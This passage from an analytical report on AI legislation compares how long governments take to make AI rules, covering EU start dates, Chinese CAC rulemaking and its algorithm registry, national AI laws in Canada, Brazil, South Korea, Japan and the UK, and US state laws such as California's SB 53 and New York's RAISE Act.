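The main dispute about the high-risk rules was over whether their start dates should be fixed. The Commission wanted the rules to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the dates now in the law as the latest possible ones. Cuatrecasas explains that Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The Commission's version would have tied the rules to the slowest part of the preparations. The rules might have applied sooner if the standards had arrived early, but companies would not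 have known when to be ready, and the Commission would have controlled the timing. Fixed dates are easier to plan around if people believe they will hold, but the EU has now moved these dates once.

Some of the supporting material will arrive close to the new dates. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still collecting comments in November 2026 on a template that certain users of stand-alone systems will need for assessing effects on people's fundamental rights. The consultation closes on 15 January 2027. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules apply, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the standards or the national authorities are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or pass another amendment.

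## Chinese rules on algorithms and generative AI

China had binding rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU took 32 months. The Chinese rules went from published draft to legal effect in four months. China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The government has been preparing one since June 2023, and more than 41 months later it has not published a draft.

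### How a ministry makes a rule

Most of China's binding AI requirements are departmental rules, which ministries and similar agencies issue themselves and which rank below statutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has led work on the main ones. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the procedure for making such rules in its *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017). The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018) divides the procedure into four stages.

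1. Planning. The agency puts the rule into its annual plan.
2. Drafting. Officials write a text and normally publish it for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the draft has to stay secret.
3. Examination. The agency's legal office checks the draft and sends it to other parts of government and to outside experts. It can open a second round of comment.
4. Decision. The agency approves and publishes the final text, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

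If a subject falls within the powers of several ministries, they must issue the rule together, and a rule that one of them issues alone is void.

A statute has to go through China's legislature, the National People's Congress, usually by way of its Standing Committee, which meets every two months. The committee normally reviews a bill at three sessions before voting. NPC Observer's *How Long Did It Take the 13th NPC to Pass a Law?* (2023) examined the 110 bills passed between 2018 and 2023. The 51 that had exactly three reviews took 9.8 months on average, and most took between six and 14 months.

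That is not especially slow, and some of the CAC's rules have taken longer. But the count starts at the first review, when ministries may already have spent years arguing over the text, and it leaves out bills that never passed. Issuing a departmental rule instead of passing a law probably saves more time before the point of first review than after it, because fewer people have to agree.

The drawback of a departmental rule is that it cannot impose new duties without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Penalties also tend to be small. The rules on recommendation algorithms cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although a company that also breaks a statute may face heavier ones.

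### Five sets of rules

The table shows complete months from the publication of each draft. The first three draft dates come from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The dates those three sets of rules took effect come from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Rules on | Draft | Final text | In effect | Months from draft to effect |
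|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 |
| Labelling of AI-made content | 14 September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 11 |
| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 6 |

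Recommendation algorithms choose what people see in a news or video feed. The Communist Party mainly worried about losing control over what the public reads, but officials later added other concerns. The final rules also protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, restrict price discrimination, and let users switch recommendations off. The rules on "deep synthesis", a milder name for deepfakes promoted by the technology company Tencent, require a visible label on synthetic content that might mislead people.

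The labelling rules of 2025 extended that duty by requiring hidden markers in a file's data as well as labels people can see. The rules took 11 months, nearly half of it after the final text was published, while companies changed their software.

The newest rules cover AI that imitates a human personality and forms an emotional relationship with the user, such as a companion chatbot. The public had the minimum 30 days to comment on the draft, over the new year. The consultation closed on 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Five agencies jointly issued the final version. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, which initially focused on keeping AI within existing controls on internet content.

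### The algorithm registry

The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms also created a registry, which the CAC has used ever since. It works as follows.

1. A company files if its algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It has ten working days from the launch of the service.
2. It describes how it trained the algorithm and how it uses it, including the datasets involved, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm's security.
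3. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number.
4. The regulator publishes a shortened version of the filing, and the company displays the number on its service.

Each filing covers one algorithm. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, because it used separate algorithms for tasks such as personalising the feed and filtering content. The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, so the registry was processing filings 11 months after the draft that proposed it.

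The deep synthesis rules and the generative AI rules later required companies to file in the same registry. Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because each new set of rules can refer to it, so the CAC doesn't have to design another disclosure system.

Generative AI also brought a second filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a dual system in which a company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed only needs to register the app locally. In practice, developers wait for the second filing to go through before opening a chatbot to the public, so it works much like a licence. The first chatbots to complete it, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect.

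The number of filed generative AI services has risen quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, there were 796 filed services and 481 locally registered apps by the end of February 2026. The CAC added 72 services and 49 apps for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 and 530. If services have kept arriving at that rate, their total passed 1,000 in late summer. These figures exclude algorithm filings, which are separate.

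### The years before the draft

The generative AI rules took four months, but that is a poor measure of lead time because the CAC had so much in place when it started.

Sheehan traces official concern about recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps for letting software decide what users read. Face-swap videos raised similar fears about deepfakes. Between 2017 and 2020, regulators responded to these fears with stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to study the options (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In December 2020, a Party plan became the first such document to call for measures on both subjects. The recommendation rules took effect 14 months after that plan, and the deep synthesis rules 25 months after it.

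The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. The rules formally covered most generative AI, including text. But the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind, and the labels they required are less useful on a chatbot's answer than on a forged video. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC decided to write new rules for nearly the same applications.

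The generative AI rules could take much of their structure from the earlier rules on algorithms. The registry and the legal basis already existed, and officials had been dealing with the companies for more than a year. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* lists the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the two data laws of 2021 as the main laws behind the present system. Without such laws, the CAC would have had no authority to impose most of the duties in its rules.

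The generative AI rules took effect four months after their own draft, 23 months after the draft that proposed the registry, 32 months after the Party plan, and about six years after the first official concern. The 32-month figure is probably the best guide for a country starting from scratch because it counts from a decision to act, though China already had an internet regulator and a cybersecurity law by then.

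The Party plan was written in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The registry and the agency were still useful when ChatGPT arrived, but the detailed requirements needed rewriting within months. This weakens one objection to starting early, that a government cannot prepare for a danger it doesn't yet understand. Some of what it builds, particularly staff, legal powers and disclosure requirements for companies, will be useful against several dangers.

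### The general AI law

In 2017 the government set a target of having a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the legislature. Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing rules and cover AI as a whole.

The draft law appeared in the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not in the plan for 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reports that the new plan promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that the change did not make the law less important or urgent, and pointed out that other bills had dropped out of the annual plans and still passed. *China's AI Law* agrees that China is not giving up on regulation, but considers a comprehensive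 framework like the EU's unlikely.

Meanwhile, lawmakers were adding AI safety and ethics to the existing Cybersecurity Law, Singh reported in October 2025. They first reviewed the amendment in September and adopted it in October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than four months after the first review. The process was quick partly because the amendment contains general commitments on AI and few specific duties for companies.

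Chinese officials have spoken more favourably of a general AI law in 2026 but have not given a date. In March the legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In its May plan, the State Council went further and spoke of accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the official summary of that year's plans, names laws on childcare and social assistance but no AI law.

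China still had no dedicated national AI statute on 3 November, when an official of the state planning agency again promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The Standing Committee ended its session three days later without passing an AI law, though it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on subjects including Antarctica and cross-border corruption, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Cities and provinces are moving ahead with their own AI legislation. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望, describes this legislation as scouting the way for future rules on AI safety.

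Counting from its announcement, the general law has taken more than 41 months so far and has not passed. If the government submitted a bill by the end of 2026 and it went through three reviews at the usual pace, it would pass between mid-2027 and early 2028, about 48 to 56 months after the announcement. The EU AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed, but that count starts later in the process, with a finished bill. The existing rules may be one reason for the delay, since ministers have less need of a general law when they can deal with each new problem in six months.

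### Whether China is faster

China has an advantage in making narrow rules quickly. The CAC can issue them without a vote in parliament, and it has put five sets into effect in four to 11 months each. But the EU took only about nine months to add its ban on sexual deepfakes to a bill already in progress. Both governments have been slower to write general laws than to add to existing work.

The rules China made quickly also address a different problem from the one behind the lead-time argument. Sheehan finds that controlling information was a central goal of the first three, and none of them specifically addresses models that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network. In September 2026 the minister of state security was still calling for China to quickly create a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control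 system* (2026). The speed of the earlier rules therefore doesn't show how quickly China could build a system for testing dangerous capabilities.

Fast rulemaking has reduced consultation less than one might expect. The generative AI draft of April 2023 required training data and a chatbot's output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated this openly, and the final version was much less restrictive. It called for developers to take effective measures to improve their data and exempted systems not offered to the public. Foreign companies have long wanted 60 to 90 days for comments, partly to allow for translation. The Regulatory Review mainly objects that officials need not publish the comments they receive or explain what they did with them. The public also cannot challenge a regulation in court.

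The rules also change often. The CAC published its generative AI draft three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect. Sheehan describes this as an iterative method, in which regulators issue new rules whenever the old ones prove inadequate and accept that this causes some confusion among companies. New rules can also add to existing duties. Under the 2026 rules, providers of human-like AI must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, in addition to the two filings a chatbot may already need.

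Regulators do much of their enforcement before launch, through the filings, so a small number of published penalties is weak evidence of lax supervision. Geopolitechs describes a case in Shanghai in June 2025 as the first in which a regulator publicly penalised Chinese companies under the generative AI rules, 22 months after the rules took effect. The city's internet regulator had ordered several services offline until they complied. Three companies restarted theirs without approval or adequate safeguards, and the regulator placed them under investigation. By late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, the CAC was also pursuing cases of missing labels and the use of AI to impersonate public figures in sales broadcasts.

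It is harder to judge how well officials examine the filings, because the CAC publishes lists of the services that have passed but not of those it has turned down. The rules were already in force when CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, but the staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors.

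## National AI laws that passed, slowed or stalled elsewhere

Japan's general AI law took three months to get through parliament. South Korea's took 53 months from the first bill. Canada's bill lapsed after 30 months, Brazil's had still not passed after 42, and Britain has been promising a law since July 2024 but has not published a bill.

| Country | First bill | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
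| South Korea | 13 July 2020 | Passed 26 December 2024 | 53 |
| Canada | 16 June 2022 | Died 6 January 2025 | 30 |
| Brazil | 3 May 2023 | Still in the lower house on 5 November 2026 | More than 42 |
| Japan | 28 February 2025 | Passed 28 May 2025 | 3 |
| UK | None | Promised 17 July 2024 | More than 28 since the promise |

### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the last of three proposed acts in Bill C-27, which dealt mostly with privacy. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, such as software for hiring or biometric identification, but left the definition of high-impact to later regulations.

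The Parliament of Canada's official record of the bill, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), gives the date of every debate and committee meeting. After the bill's introduction, the House of Commons debated it on six days and the industry committee met on it 34 times, a total of 40 days of parliamentary work in 935 days. Five long gaps with no debates or meetings account for about 20 of the 30 months.

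| Gap | Days |
|---|---|
| Introduction to first debate (June to November 2022) | 141 |
| Between the second and third debates (November 2022 to March 2023) | 99 |
| Referral to first committee meeting (April to September 2023) | 155 |
| Committee break (May to September 2024) | 113 |
| Last committee meeting to the bill's death (September 2024 to January 2025) | 102 |

Some of this time was ordinary summer recess, and officials kept working through it. The dispute over the bill's scope also took time. In autumn 2023, after the committee had begun hearing witnesses, the minister proposed listing seven classes of high-impact system and adding duties for general-purpose AI, which the original bill had not covered. The witnesses were therefore commenting on a text that the government was rewriting. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, suggested that the government consider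 withdrawing the bill.

The committee paused its clause-by-clause review in May 2024, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, an online database, and confirmed in November that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025. On 6 January 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and that Parliament was prorogued. The prorogation ended the session, and government bills still in progress died with it, including this one, which had already stalled.

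Even if AIDA had passed, nobody would have had to comply with it for some time. The government expected to need about two years after passage to consult on the first regulations, write them and bring them into force.

Canada has since addressed the subject through separate measures, none of which is a general AI law. In June 2026 the government published an AI strategy and introduced bills on privacy and on children's use of social media (Karadeglija, *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, 2026). It introduced the privacy bill on 15 June, almost exactly four years after C-27 (CP24, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). The bill's rules on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge, will probably not take effect before 2028 (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada’s new surveillance pricing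 rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026).

### Brazil

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate began with a full draft, which a commission of legal experts had spent most of 2022 preparing, but still took 19 months to pass it.

The Brazilian Senate's special committee voted on the AI bill a year later than planned, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had presented a favourable report and a replacement text in June 2024, but the parties kept arguing over clauses that required AI systems to respect the "integrity of information" and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, and the committee approved the rest on 5 December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported. The full Senate passed the bill five days later, after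 senators had submitted almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

The Senate then took 97 days to send the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the other house of Congress. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the covering letter was sent on 17 March 2025. The Chamber's president set up a 33-member committee in April, through Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

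More than 13 months after the last of those hearings, the Chamber had not voted. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote in June 2026 because the text was still being drafted and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. He was cautious because, under the constitution, if the Chamber changes the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

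The Chamber also has to consider a companion bill, proposed by the executive, that would create the national system for regulating AI (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). Under the constitution, only the president can propose a law that creates federal agencies. The business newspaper's columnist feared that the main bill would reduce the legal certainty it promises. Copyright is another source of conflict, because the main bill would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The general election of October 2026 took deputies away from Brasília for much of the second half of the year.

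Unlike Canada's bill, Brazil's AI bill should survive the change of legislature in February 2027. The Chamber's rules normally shelve unfinished bills at that point but exempt those that came from the Senate, so a Senate bill can stay pending for a very long time.

### South Korea

South Korean legislators introduced the first of several AI bills in July 2020. A subcommittee merged seven of them in February 2023, and the merged text stayed in committee for 15 months. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected to its principle of allowing new AI products first and regulating them afterwards. All the bills lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

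The next Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in less than seven months. According to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026), the vote followed an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties. It took place 12 days after the Assembly impeached the president, so a political crisis doesn't necessarily stop a bill that both sides want. Legislators also had four years of earlier drafts to work from.

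South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, a year and a day after its promulgation, according to the dates in CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). Officials needed much of that year because the Act leaves important details to an enforcement decree, and the science ministry was still revising its draft of the decree in the autumn of 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

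Companies in South Korea will not face normal enforcement until 2027 at the earliest. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the ministry may still act in exceptional circumstances, and it planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revising the Act. If fines begin in January 2027, they will come 78 months after the first bill.

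Opinions differ on the delay. Start-ups complained that the law's language was vague and that compliance could hold them back, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). A year without fines gives them time to find out what the ministry expects. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is much more critical. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium" and notes that the government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggests more interest in growth than in oversight.

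### Japan's three-month law

Japan passed its AI law quickly, even counting the preparation. An expert group began studying the question in August 2024, nine months before the final vote. The cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. The lower house passed it on 24 April and the upper house on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence*. The law took effect a week later, except for some provisions that took effect in September.

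Japan's AI Promotion Act contained little for anyone to oppose. It sets out principles, gives the government the job of promoting AI, and calls for a national plan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* says the law deliberately avoids strict rules and penalties that might discourage development. The main duty on companies, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, is that they "shall cooperate" with government measures. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* confirms that the Act imposes no monetary penalties.

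The South Korean law requires much more. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing a government inspection and ignoring a corrective order among the grounds for a fine.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First bill to passage | 3 months | 53 months |
| Passage to entry into force | 7 days | 12 months |
| General duties on companies | Cooperate with government measures | Label generative AI; tell users about high-impact AI |
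| High-impact uses, such as healthcare | No specific duties | Human oversight and risk management |
| Most powerful models | No specific duties | Safety measures |
| Foreign companies | No specific duties | Larger ones must appoint a local representative |
| Maximum fine | None | 30 million won (about $20,000), mostly suspended |

A government that used Japan's three months as its estimate of L would be planning for the time it takes to pass a statement of policy. The Act may suit Japan, where the government was more worried about slow adoption of AI than about its dangers, but it gives no agency the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

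Laws that require little tend to pass faster, partly because companies have no reason to lobby against a law that costs them nothing. But South Korea spent 53 months on a law whose largest fine would be insignificant to a big developer.

### Britain's promised bill

In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, by Edwards and Bond, gives the full wording. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within the next year. Ministers delayed it in 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration.

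By early 2026 there was little urgency left. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought the national testing institute, which has no statutory basis, did not need extra legal powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

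Concern returned in the autumn under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, but the government did not bring back a bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that in September the government declined to back a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was considering narrower measures. Narayan argued that copyright law and a shortage of data centres already ruled out building such a system in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought he overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but usually commits no crime. Days later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

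The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks AI legislation is necessary now. *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI. For example, the government cannot demand access to a model, require companies to report incidents, or stop a release.

Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement on AI safety before pursuing domestic legislation (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

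The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the reasons on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that Britain might lose its access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and he said no single country could pass one on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials reportedly worry that the testing institute could likewise lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

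South Korea is a counterexample to the second claim, since it has passed a law with duties for developers of the most powerful models. The worry about access is harder to dismiss, because neither South Korea nor the EU shows what an American company would do if a medium-sized country imposed strict rules alone. South Korea has suspended most enforcement of its law, and the EU, which has similar duties, is a much larger market than Britain.

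Britain has therefore spent almost all of its 28 months waiting for ministers to decide whether they want a bill, which they still have not done. Canada's delay was different because legislators there had a bill but repeatedly set it aside.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Chile

Three more governments completed general AI laws within a few weeks of each other. Kazakhstan's president signed one on 17 November 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed one on 10 December, and Taiwan's legislature passed one on 23 December. All three were in force by March 2026.

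Taiwan's AI law is a basic law like Japan's, with principles and instructions to ministries but no penalties for companies. Vietnam's law imposes binding duties that depend on how risky a system is, and it gives existing systems between 12 and 18 months to comply. Laws passed quickly usually contain few binding requirements, but Vietnam's is an exception. The country had already included a chapter on AI in a broader digital technology law in June 2025, and its one-party legislature rarely delays government bills.

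Chile has been slower. The government introduced a risk-based bill in May 2024, and the lower house passed it in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

### Why the average of finished laws is too low

Japan's AI law took three months, the EU AI Act took 37 from proposal to signature, and South Korea's law took 53. Their average of 31 months is an incomplete guide to how long a general AI law takes, because it leaves out Canada and Brazil, whose legislatures spent 30 months and more than 42 months, respectively, without enacting one.

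Brazil's 42 months are a censored duration, meaning that the process was still unfinished when the count stopped. The same is true of the American testing centre's 36 months without a statute. Excluding such cases would discard the information that the process takes at least that long, but it would be wrong to treat 42 months as Brazil's final total.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case for as long as they observed it. For bills, each time one passes, the estimator multiplies the result so far by the share of bills then in progress that did not pass. Bills that leave the count for another reason don't change the result, but they reduce the number in progress at the next step.

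| Month | Event | Bills in progress just before | Calculation | Estimated share not yet passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Japan's passes | 5 | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 30 | Canada's dies | 4 | No change | 80% |
| 37 | The EU's passes | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 | 53% |
| 42 | Brazil's count ends | 2 | No change | 53% |
| 53 | South Korea's passes | 1 | 0.53 × 0/1 | 0% |

The median is 53 months, the first month at which the last column falls to 50% or less. That is 22 months longer than the average for the finished laws.

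Canada's bill died and cannot pass later, so its death is better counted as a separate outcome. The table instead treats it like Brazil's bill, as if its outcome were unknown. Japan's passage accounts for 20% of the total. Canada's bill was one of the four then in progress, so its death accounts for a quarter of the remaining 80%, or another 20%. The EU's passage accounts for a third of the remaining 60%, and South Korea's for the last 40%. By this estimate, 40% of bills have passed by month 37 and 80% by month 53, and the other 20% never pass. The median time to passage is still 53 months if bills that never pass are counted as taking forever.

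Five cases are too few to support much more than this illustration. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bills not yet passed at month 37 runs from about 5% to 100%. The median also depends on how South Korea is counted. If its effort is treated as two bills, one that died after 46 months and a new one that passed after six, the median drops to 37 months and the average for finished laws drops to 15.

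The choice of countries matters just as much. If Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan each took no more than a year from the main bill's arrival in parliament, adding them to the original five lowers the median to 12 months or less. Also adding Chile, whose bill is still pending after more than a year, raises it back to 37 months.

All these versions count from when a bill exists, so they leave out Britain and China. Both governments announced a general AI law, more than 28 and 41 months ago respectively, but neither has published a draft. Counting from the announcement would include them and would be closer to the lead time that matters to a government deciding when to start.

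## State laws and federal orders in the United States

The United States has no general AI law, but it has used two quicker methods, state legislation and executive orders. California's law on the most powerful models took effect 11 months after a state senator introduced it. President Biden's executive order on AI took effect the day he signed it in October 2023, and his successor revoked it 14 months later. The table gives complete months from each start date.

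| Measure | Start | Months to effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Introduced 7 February 2024 | Never | Governor vetoed it in month 7 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced 7 January 2025 | 11 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | 21 | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Introduced 10 April 2024 | 32 | Repealed before it applied; its replacement applies from 1 January 2027 |
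| Federal executive order | Signed 30 October 2023 | 0 | President Trump revoked it in month 14 |
| Federal reporting rule | Ordered 30 October 2023 | Never | Proposed in month 10, never finished |

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 covered "frontier" models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. It passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. According to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener amended the bill heavily in August on industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Digital Policy Alert, *Vetoed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

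The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis legislators received a year later, reprints much of Newsom's veto message. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

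The same document describes both bills in enough detail to compare them.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Assess the risks; no release if they are unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
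| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None to oversee developers |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

### Why SB 53 took less than a year

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a policy. They published their final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January, and its early version was largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0.

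On 8 July, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener rewrote the bill to add transparency requirements. Newsom signed it 83 days later, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Wiener saved time by using a bill that had already passed the Senate, which then only had to accept the Assembly's version. It did so by 29 votes to 8. The EU later used the same shortcut for its ban on sexual deepfakes.

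The last stage was hurried. Legislators amended the bill on 5 September and passed it on 13 September, suspending procedural rules three times in between. The committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

The failed bill and the expert report helped SB 53 win the governor's signature, but they did not speed its passage through the legislature, which took eight months compared with under seven for SB 1047. Wiener knew which provisions Newsom had rejected, and Newsom could sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned. Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as responsive to the report's recommendations. Counting from SB 1047, California took 22 months to put a frontier AI law into effect, which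 is the better figure for a government that has not yet debated such a law.

The law also required few changes from companies that were already careful. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law sets no standard for its safety measures. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

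Anthropic had an interest in a law that would require its competitors to do what it was already doing. Other parts of the industry were less supportive, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill to the end. To reduce such opposition, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Writing existing practice into law still has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic made this point when it published its compliance plan for SB 53. But the law gives California no power to test a model or stop its release, so the 11 months measure how long it takes to require disclosure. California has been trying to get stronger powers since February 2024 and still doesn't have them.

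### New York and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history, although it needed only one bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, about three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later and agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The original would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Winter and Bullock consider transparency laws like these two politically realistic, unlike an international ban on frontier development.

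Colorado passed its AI Act faster than either, in 28 days, finishing on the last day of the 2024 session. The Act required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Governor Jared Polis signed it that May but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried in a special session in August 2025, could not agree, and postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

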